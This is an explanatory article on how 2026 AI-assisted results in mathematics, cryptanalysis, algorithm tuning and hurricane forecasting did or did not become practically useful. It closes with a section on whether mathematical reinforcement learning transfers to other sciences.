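The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to each small parcel of a fluid. How the parcel moves next depends on the pressure around it, friction with its neighbors and any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. At a singularity this calculation fails because the fluid's speed has grown without limit. Friction works against singularities by evening out differences in speed, but mathematicians did not know whether it always prevents them.

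OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a vortex in which friction is too weak to keep the fluid's speed finite. Fluid spirals in toward a vertical axis and escapes upward and downward. The core's radius shrinks with the square root of the time left before the singularity, so when that time falls by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes 100 times thinner. The fluid in it moves slightly more than 100 times faster, but there is so much less of it that the core's energy drops to about a hundredth of its earlier value. This is how the speed can grow without limit while the energy stays finite.

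The proof also relies on an outside force. Any flow satisfies the equations if the right force acts on it, so a mathematician can choose any flow, calculate the part of its acceleration that pressure and friction don't explain, and attribute that part to an outside force. But the prize problem allows only a smooth force, and the force needed for the vortex alone becomes infinite in a ring around the core. The proof therefore adds ripples to the ring. They grow by taking energy from the vortex, and the momentum they carry from place to place cancels the infinite part of the force, leaving a smooth one.

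Charles Fefferman's official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four acceptable answers. Two are proofs that smooth flows stay smooth when no outside force acts, and the other two are proofs that smooth flows can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI proved both of the breakdown statements. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, many experts leave the force out when they state the problem, so some may see the solution as a loophole. Terence Tao's post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, on his blog What's new, says mathematicians now widely expect singularities to be possible even without the force. On November 20, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced another solution, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as stronger than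 OpenAI's. It got very little attention because Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

An aircraft designer has no reason to care which version is true, because even a singularity with no outside force would occur at a scale where the equations no longer describe a real fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, while real fluids consist of molecules. A rough calculation for water, using the vortex's scaling and setting its unknown constants to one, gives a core with a radius of one nanometer, about the width of three water molecules, when the speed reaches about a kilometer per second. The speed is still finite at that point, but the water can no longer be treated as a smooth fluid.

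Computer simulations never get near that scale. A computer can't store the speed of the air at every point, so engineers divide the air into cells and calculate a few values for each one. In a global weather model, a cell may be ten kilometers wide. Modelers add formulas, tuned to measurements, to account for swirls too small for the cells to capture. Aircraft designers also check the results in wind tunnels and test flights. A singularity inside a cell would hardly affect the cell's average, because the energy and momentum of the singularity's core shrink toward zero as its speed grows. Freiberger likewise writes that the result does not affect the situations in which people use the equations.

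### The Riemann hypothesis and encryption

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis mainly changes the status of other results, because mathematicians had long used the hypothesis as a working assumption. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) notes that they had proved hundreds of theorems of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", which now hold without that condition.

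One of these theorems, the Riemann hypothesis, limits the error in the standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below a given number. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and the proof guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 18 billion, or roughly one part in 120 million. But mathematicians had already counted these primes by computer and found that the estimate was off by only about 0.2 billion, so they learn something new from the guarantee only for ranges too large to count.

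Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of functions related to the zeta function. These functions describe primes in particular sequences, such as the primes that end in 7. Gary Miller's 1976 test for primes relied on the generalized hypothesis, so the test is now proven correct.

Programmers are still unlikely to switch to Miller's test. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, the test needs to try only the whole numbers up to twice the square of the natural logarithm of the number being tested. For a 1,024-bit prime, a common size in RSA encryption, that is still about a million trials. Michael Rabin's randomized version uses forty. Miller's test would take about 25,000 times as long to remove a risk of error that programmers already accept. Another fast test, available since 2002, also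 gives certainty and doesn't depend on an unproved hypothesis.

The proof doesn't break encryption either. The Riemann hypothesis describes how many primes there are in a given range, which doesn't reveal the two primes behind an RSA key. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ primes with 1,024 bits, and counting them more exactly doesn't shorten the search. Attackers also never needed the proof. A code-breaking program that worked only if the hypothesis was true would have worked just as well in 2025, because the hypothesis was already true.

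A fast way to factor large numbers would be dangerous. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) warns that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions" that AI might overturn. An attacker could run a new factoring algorithm the day it was found, without understanding why it worked.

Yates compares the Riemann hypothesis to knowledge of the atom before nuclear power, when nobody could have foreseen how that knowledge would be used. One weakness of this comparison is that nobody could build on the structure of the atom until physicists discovered it, whereas for 167 years anyone could have designed a product by assuming the hypothesis was true. If the hypothesis itself had an important use, somebody would probably have found it by now, so any unexpected uses are more likely to come from the ideas in the proof.

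### Multiplying large matrices

Computers multiply matrices constantly, in video games, AI models and many other programs. If two matrices each have n rows and n columns, their product has n² entries, and the ordinary method uses n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. His method still works when each of the four entries is itself a large matrix, so a program can split a matrix into quarters, split those again, and save an eighth of the multiplications at every level. Two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns can be split ten times, which cuts the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. In general, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.807 instead of n³.

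The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n × n matrices can match or get arbitrarily close to. It can't be less than 2, because a program has to write down n² entries. Researchers had lowered the best known value to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, and in November proved that no method can do better. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, had wondered whether anyone would improve on 2.25, but he writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it never occurred to him that somebody would prove it optimal.

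Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a version of the method that makes the saving easier to see. It uses polynomials, such as 3 + 2z + 5z², which a computer stores as lists of numbers. Suppose a computer has to multiply a single polynomial by eleven others. Pass combines each neighboring pair of the eleven by shifting the second polynomial one place and subtracting it from the first, which gives ten polynomials. The computer multiplies each of these by the single polynomial, shifts the answers and adds them up. Almost everything cancels, leaving the first product at one end, the last at the other, and a gap between them. The computer can then work out all eleven products one after another, and the gap has room for part of a twelfth.

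Ten multiplications now do nearly the work of twelve, though on slightly longer polynomials. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and adapts it to rows as well as columns, which gives a way to multiply matrices. Groups of ten give an exponent of about 2.37, roughly the old record. Groups of a hundred give about 2.26, and larger groups bring the exponent arbitrarily close to 2.25.

The method saves work only after a huge number of repetitions. With groups of ten and twenty variables, a single use of the trick produces about 4 × 10²¹ products, and matrices too small to need that many gain nothing. Alman and Yu (2024) point out in *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* that the usual way of designing such algorithms quickly leads to large constant factors. The exponent doesn't include these factors, but they affect how long a computation takes.

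Suppose the new method takes C × n^2.25 steps, where C is a constant, and Strassen's takes n^2.807. The new method takes fewer steps once n^0.557 is greater than C.

| Constant C | New method wins above | Storage for one matrix that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240,000 rows | 0.5 terabytes |
| 1 million | 6 × 10¹⁰ rows | 3 × 10¹⁰ terabytes |
| 1 billion | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ rows | 2 × 10²¹ terabytes |

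If the constant were one million, storing a single matrix large enough for the new method to be faster would take about 30 billion one-terabyte drives. These constants are illustrations, and even the largest may be far too low. Pass calls the real constants "enormous" and the algorithm "galactic", computer scientists' term for methods that are faster only on inputs too large for any computer on Earth.

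Even small constant factors matter when two exponents are close. Strassen's method multiplies four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications, and a method that uses 48 lowers the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. But an existing version of the 48-multiplication method has a constant factor of 7, compared with 5 for the best version of Strassen's. Going by those figures, the 48-multiplication method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have more than about 7 billion rows. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) therefore tries to reduce the constant instead of the exponent.

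Engineers used Claude Shannon's limit on noisy channels as a target. OpenAI's proof that no method can beat an exponent of 9/4 sets a limit for matrix multiplication, but it is too far below current methods for engineers to use it to decide when to stop looking for faster ones. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the lower bound applies at every size and requires at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, while Strassen's method takes about 170 billion and the ordinary method a trillion. Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing.

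### A faster way to solve logic puzzles

Researchers have calculated concrete figures for another of the year's galactic algorithms. In a 3-SAT problem, a computer has to assign "true" or "false" to each variable in a list so that a set of conditions all hold. Each condition, called a clause, involves at most three variables. Chip designers and schedulers solve large problems similar to this. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the running time of every 3-SAT algorithm grows by at least some fixed factor with each added variable. Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted this hypothesis in October 2026.

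Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, used Claude models to help work out how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best known methods. For counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem with as many clauses as variables, the threshold was originally about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements reduced it to about 2^420, but the observable universe contains only around 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write such a problem down. Better engineering won't solve this, because Majdoddin also showed that no algorithm built on the same general plan can beat the best known methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables.

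Today's SAT solvers guess values, and when they reach a contradiction, they add a condition that stops them from repeating the mistake. They have no good worst-case guarantee, but they often handle industrial problems with millions of variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat them. He also asks what, apart from breaking codes, people could do with a fast, exact method for every problem of this type that they can't already do by other means.

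### Linear programming

Linear programming is the best evidence that theory can eventually improve practical software. A bakery with limited flour and oven time could use it to decide how much bread and cake to make. On a graph, the possible plans fill a flat shape with straight sides, and one of its corners is always a best plan. With 1,000 products, the shape has 1,000 dimensions and far too many corners to check. George Dantzig's 1947 simplex method starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighboring corner is better.

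In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed shapes on which the simplex method visits every corner. With 50 variables, that takes about 10¹⁵ steps. Real problems rarely look like this, and the method usually needs only a few times as many steps as there are constraints, so companies kept using it.

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that another approach, the ellipsoid method, always runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The method surrounds the solution with a stretched ball, tests the center, discards the half that can't contain the solution, and draws a slightly smaller stretched ball around the rest. With 1,000 variables, each step is guaranteed to remove only about 0.05 percent of the volume. At that minimum rate, narrowing the search a millionfold in every direction could take about 28 million steps, while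 the simplex method might need a few thousand. Despite its much better guarantee, the ellipsoid method was too slow to replace the simplex method.

Five years later, Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs published an interior-point method, which cuts through the middle of the shape instead of following its edges. It also had a polynomial guarantee, and later versions were fast on real problems. Commercial solvers now offer both interior-point and simplex methods, and sometimes run them side by side and keep whichever answer comes first. Competition from the new methods also led programmers to improve the simplex method. Robert Bixby, who developed the solver CPLEX, estimated in 2002 that better algorithms had made linear programs about a thousand times faster to solve since the late 1980s, and that faster computers had brought a similar gain on top of that.

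OpenAI's new algorithm has a stronger guarantee than either Khachiyan's or Karmarkar's. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method is only weakly polynomial, because the number of operations can grow when the data contain longer numbers. A price of 3.14159265 can therefore require more steps than a price of 3. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. Stephen Smale included finding such an algorithm on his 1998 list of problems for the next century.

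Most solvers store each number with about sixteen digits, so businesses rarely suffer from the weakness that the new guarantee removes. A polynomial limit can also be very high. An algorithm that needed n¹⁰ steps would count as polynomial but take 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 variables. In 1985, Éva Tardos found a strongly polynomial algorithm for an important special case, sending goods through a network as cheaply as possible, but the fastest software for that task has mostly used other methods. Still, only five years passed between Khachiyan's impractical method and Karmarkar's practical one, so the new algorithm may lead to a useful method even if nobody ever runs it.

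The other result concerns the simplex method. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges, which is six minus three. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough edges. Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 that needs about 5 percent more. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions is always enough. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration that tried to settle the conjecture in 2010, and OpenAI has now disproved it.

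Huiberts concludes that no simplex method that moves only between exact corners can be fast on every problem. But the smallest shape in OpenAI's proof has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, according to an AI tool that Huiberts used, and real solvers don't move only between exact corners. One of their tricks is to nudge the limits slightly, so that the bakery has 100.0003 kilograms of flour instead of 100. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with this kind of nudging run in polynomial time. Together, the two results prove that a trick programmers already used speeds up the method, which is useful to know but doesn't require them to change anything.

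### Methods can matter more than answers

To build on OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof, other researchers needed to know how it worked as well as its result, an exponent of 9/4. The proof showed that faster algorithms exist without constructing one. On October 27, 25 days after OpenAI released the proof, Shpilka (2026) published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Pass's version followed three days later. Maier lists further work that extended the bound to other number systems and showed that this kind of argument cannot get below 9/4.

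Pass's trick for combining polynomials might also be useful on its own, since signal processing and some newer kinds of encryption constantly multiply polynomials. It is an open question whether the trick saves any time on polynomials of everyday size, but a modest saving there would be more useful to engineers than the exponent.

The Navier–Stokes proof also depended on a method that people had developed for a less famous result. By 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had produced a singularity in a frictionless fluid by stacking infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. According to Quanta Magazine, the external force they applied to the fluid was too rough to meet the terms of the prize, but both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work.

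The ripple technique in OpenAI's proof may give turbulence researchers ideas, but it can't replace their models. Those models estimate the momentum that small swirls carry on average, which is similar to the momentum carried by the ripples. But the proof uses ripples designed to carry exactly the right momentum, while an engineer has to predict what swirls in a real flow will do.

### What can a proof contribute if nobody can read it?

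The Riemann proof is much harder to learn from. Alpöge tried to produce a written version and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Reading it at ten pages a day would take 68 years. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

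An unreadable proof can still be very useful when people only need to know that the statement is true. In 2009, researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, which a computer checked. Someone who builds a drone on seL4 can rely on that result without reading the proof. AI that writes long, dull, correct proofs could make such guarantees much cheaper, which may be more useful than solving famous problems.

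The Riemann hypothesis is different because people relied on it before it was proved. To get more than certainty from the proof, a person or an AI system has to find the important ideas among its 17 million lines. McBurnett quotes Tao's argument that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which means explaining a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

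For now, mathematicians may learn more from a weaker theorem. In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros of the zeta function in part of the region where the full hypothesis forbids them. Alpöge's proof implies the same result and much more. But according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through the October proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

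## Where has AI research become useful quickly?

AI research has already had quick practical effects in cryptography, computing and weather forecasting. These came from a better attack on a security scheme, small changes to ordinary software, and a model that learned from old weather records, not from the famous proofs of 2026. An attack that Anthropic published in July 2026 eliminated a candidate from a US standards competition the next day. By comparison, polar codes took ten years to reach phones, which is fast for mathematics.

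### The end of HAWK

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could forge most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for new schemes that would resist such a computer. One of the schemes submitted, HAWK, came from an international team that included Leo Ducas of Leiden University. In May 2026 it was one of nine schemes still under consideration after 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

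Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found a better way to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised the model on how to run the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

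The attack cuts HAWK's key strength roughly in half. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. For a small version of HAWK, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, and doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and keys that large would make it uncompetitive.

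Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours of the public announcement, and that HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours. The designers had seen the attack in June, so they had more than a day to consider it, but outsiders could still check it very quickly. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that the attack is a program that runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, which the designers had published as a challenge. Anyone could run the program and see whether it recovered the key.

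Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) called HAWK "broken". Ducas disputes that in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), because HAWK can still be used securely, though more slowly. His colleague Daan van Gent, working with Ludo Pulles, had already made progress toward an attack and thinks only "one modest step" was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. Green notes that the attack combines well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics.

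So HAWK is weak evidence that AI can start a new line of research, and better evidence that it can finish an existing one. A field with many experts and many half-finished ideas may offer plenty of chances for AI to do the latter.

### Fast attacks and slow defenses

HAWK's failure did little harm because nobody was using it yet. A flaw in a scheme that people rely on would be much more serious, because an attacker can use it the same day, while defenders have to replace software on millions of machines. In 2005, for example, researchers showed that SHA-1, a function that many digital signatures depended on, was weaker than its designers had intended. Major browsers didn't stop trusting website certificates that used it until 2017.

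Two results in September 2026 concerned the factoring problem behind RSA encryption. The company founded by RSA's inventors once published a list of large numbers as factoring challenges. On September 3, Eric Lu factored the 260-digit RSA-260, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), breaking a record set in February 2020. PostQuantum.com reported that the slightly larger RSA-896 was factored sixteen days later, with help from Claude. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the two primes, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

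Neither result endangers ordinary web traffic. *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of a key the size of RSA-260 at 74 bits. The 2,048-bit keys common today have a strength of about 112 bits, so breaking one the same way would take more than a hundred billion times as much work.

By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had found other cryptographic weaknesses, which they reported to the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

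In computer security, AI's fast effects are partly harmful. The Inquirer (2026) describes an August industry letter whose signers expected AI to carry out more cyberattacks, and more complicated ones, in the following months. They also wrote that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Green thinks the timing is fortunate because organizations are already replacing RSA and similar methods due to quantum computers, so AI can test the replacements before most people depend on them, much as it did with HAWK.

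### Programs that improve by trial and error

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs. The user supplies a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a second program that scores each version.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that then runs without human help. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs from its database and shows them, with their scores, to a language model. The model proposes a change, often to just a few lines. AlphaEvolve makes the change, runs the new program and scores it, starting with easy tests so that it can discard bad programs with little computation. Promising versions go back into the database as starting points for later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this to natural selection.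 The language model can make many bad suggestions without harm because the evaluator rejects them, much as Lean rejects a faulty step in a proof.

One of the first uses was in Google's data centers, where software has to decide which machine should run each job. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, and machine B has 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free. If the job goes to B, B has 2 cores and 72 gigabytes left, and much of that memory may sit idle because there are too few cores to use it.

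AlphaEvolve found a simple rule that tends to avoid this waste. The job would take half of A's free cores and half of its free memory. The rule adds those two fractions and the ratio of each to the other, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 3. On B the job would take half of the free cores but only a tenth of the free memory, so the total is 0.5 + 0.1 + 5 + 0.2 = 5.8. The rule picks the machine with the lower total, so the job goes to A.

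Google's engineers tested the rule in a simulator on past records of jobs and machines, then on recent records that AlphaEvolve had not seen. After they installed it everywhere, the rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. By May 2025 it had been running for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

AlphaEvolve also sped up the matrix multiplications that Google uses to train its Gemini models. Chips handle a large matrix in small blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip's memory and the shape of the matrix. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the blocks, which made this part of the software 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Engineers had previously spent months on this kind of tuning, and AlphaEvolve did it in days. Unlike the new matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4, the rule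 saves time on real matrices, because it leaves the mathematical operation unchanged.

AlphaEvolve also did well in pure mathematics. On more than 50 open problems that involve finding a better example of a mathematical object, it matched the best known answer about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. In one case, it found a way for 593 spheres in eleven dimensions to touch a central sphere without overlapping, when the record was 592. The savings at Google came from using the same method on the company's own software and did not depend on these mathematical results.

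Google has since used the system more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that in two days the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that used to take months. The system also cut the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for a given request by 20 percent. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest AI models. FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4 percent, saving more than 15,000 kilometers a year. Those figures imply that the original routes totaled only about 150,000 kilometers a year, so this was a large improvement to a small operation. In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

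The user still has to write a good evaluator, which can take much longer than the search. If a data center scored its scheduling program only on how full the machines were, for example, the program might never start the largest jobs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find the hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside the system's scope.

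### Hurricane forecasts

Conventional weather models use supercomputers to solve the equations for how air moves and how heat flows through it. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext is instead trained on past weather to predict what the atmosphere will do next. To forecast up to 15 days ahead, it starts from current conditions, predicts the weather a short time later, and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

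Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that a 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's chips, so forecasters can generate 1,000 possible futures for a storm. If the storm hits a city in 150 of them, its risk is about 15 percent. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would normally take meteorologists about ten years.

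The model has also done well at forecasting storms in real time. Through September 6, 2026, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths had errors up to 30 percent smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In 2025, by the center's own count, the model was only slightly better than the official forecasts, and only at short range.

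In early October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the DeepMind model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin.

The model's forecasts of storm strength are less impressive. In the 2026 figures, they only matched the official forecasts and were less accurate than an older method that blends several models and corrects for their usual errors. The center's blended forecast was also more accurate for Isaias.

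This success did not depend on new theorems. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, told NPR that AI models do not rely on "the governing equations of the atmosphere", so whether those equations allow a singularity does not affect their forecasts. They need data instead, and WeatherNext trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms, which scientists had gathered over decades from satellites, aircraft, ships and weather stations.

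AI models still depend on conventional, physics-based forecasting, which helped to produce that data. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that physics-based models built the baseline on which the AI models trained. Most AI models also begin each forecast with an estimate of current conditions from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, according to the South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026).

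Forecasters can also find out quickly whether a new model works. They can score Friday's forecast on Friday, and the National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours during a hurricane. Its database lists the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970. Developers can test a model without waiting for a storm by holding back a few past seasons from its training data.

New hurricane models usually take years to refine. The National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the blended forecasts that its forecasters consult. Meteorologists accepted the model without knowing why it works so well, but they could see how accurate it had been. Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami says that not knowing makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable".

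The same checks showed that in 2025 the European Centre's own AI model predicted the paths of storms well but predicted their strength worse than a simple guess from historical averages. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error in predicted strength to a third of its original size when they applied it to the 2025 storms.

Human forecasters still decide what to tell the public, partly because the models' predictions can change sharply from one run to the next, which makes it harder for officials to decide whether to evacuate a town. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error in predicting the storm's path, but its forecasts jumped back and forth while the official forecast moved steadily east.

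### What made these results fast?

All of these results were information, so people could copy them wherever they needed them. They were also easy to check, either by running a program or by comparing a prediction with what happened. Putting them to use then took few physical steps. Google had to update its software, and the hurricane center had to add another forecast to the ones it already used.

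When AI research becomes useful quickly, the physical work may have been done earlier, as it was for weather forecasting. Researchers could test WeatherNext without launching a satellite because governments had been launching them for decades. AI learned to predict the shapes of proteins from a similar archive of laboratory measurements. Where no such archive exists, somebody has to collect the data first, however good the model is.

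Anthropic's other cryptography result of July 2026 took longer to check than to find. The same model, Mythos Preview, produced it at about the same cost. It concerns AES, a cipher that protects data almost everywhere. The standard version scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study weaker versions to learn how much safety margin it has. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it to see whether it works. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Green says it is still unclear how much of the speedup would remain if somebody worked out every detail.

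Even after that month of checking, nothing changed for users, because real AES has at least ten rounds. The exponent of 9/4 fits the pattern even less well. It has no practical use, although it is pure information, other researchers had re-proved it within a month, and nobody needs a laboratory or a factory to use it. The factors of RSA-260 have no practical use either, although anyone can verify them instantly.

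Easy checking and copying can therefore bring a result into use sooner, but only if the result is useful. In the cases that worked, the result addressed a problem that somebody already had, and did so at a realistic size. NIST had invited people to attack HAWK, Google was already paying for idle machines, and the hurricane center already had to publish forecasts. Similarly, mathematical theories have historically reached products fastest when engineers were already waiting for them.

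Even one physical step can delay the benefit of an AI's discovery. AlphaEvolve found a few unnecessary bits in a circuit on one of Google's AI chips, and designers confirmed that the circuit would work without them. But the change couldn't save power until Google manufactured the next chip, and designing a chip often takes years. Other design software found the same redundancy at a later stage, so Google might have saved the power without AlphaEvolve.

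Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, used AlphaEvolve to run some of its simulations of molecules about four times faster. Its technical lead for machine learning says that companies can now screen candidate molecules "in days rather than months". That seems generous, since a fourfold gain alone would turn three months into about three weeks. Chemists still have to make and test the molecules that pass the screening, which takes as long as before.

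## Does an AI that is good at mathematics also become good at other sciences?

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext only forecasts the weather, so its success is weak evidence of how well AI can do chemistry. The models that solved the famous mathematical problems of 2026 can attempt questions on any subject. Whether skill in mathematics makes them better at chemistry depends a lot on how companies train them.

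### How a model learns from right answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Its developers then improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software changes the model so that successful behavior becomes more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, because the software needs a huge number of accurate scores.

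Suppose a model is asked how many primes there are below 100. The answer is 25. The model writes 16 solutions, and four of them reach that answer. A program scores those four as 1 and the rest as 0, for an average of 0.25. The training software then makes the steps in each correct solution more likely, because it scored 0.75 above the average, and the steps in each wrong one slightly less likely, because it scored 0.25 below. If all 16 had been right, or all wrong, every score would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing, so developers look for problems that a model solves only some of the time.

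The model can learn to reason without being shown how. It is more likely to reach the right answer when it checks its result a second way or backs out of a dead end, so after training on many thousands of problems it does these things more often. It also tends to write more before answering. If the developers let it run code during training, it can learn when running code helps.

Chemists need those habits as much as mathematicians do, and that is the main reason to expect the skill to spread. But a model may also learn habits from mathematics that fail elsewhere. Nearly every mathematical training problem has one right answer and comes with all the information needed to reach it. In a laboratory, the sample may be contaminated, and there may not yet be enough evidence to reach an answer. A model also needs facts it can't learn from mathematics, such as which enzymes the human liver makes.

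### Training on mathematics alone

The cleanest test is to train a model only on mathematics and see what else improves. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small open model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, using only the final answers to the problems. They trained other copies to imitate a larger model's written solutions to the same problems, keeping only the correct ones.

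The table gives some of the scores, in percent, with the better of two imitation copies at mathematics in the last column.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
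| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on all eight of the study's tests outside mathematics, while imitation lowered it on six of them. This suggests that skill in mathematics can carry over to other subjects, and that the method of training matters as much as the subject. The gains varied widely. The model improved by 15 points on science questions without studying any science, but by less than three points on medical questions, which probably depend more on remembering facts.

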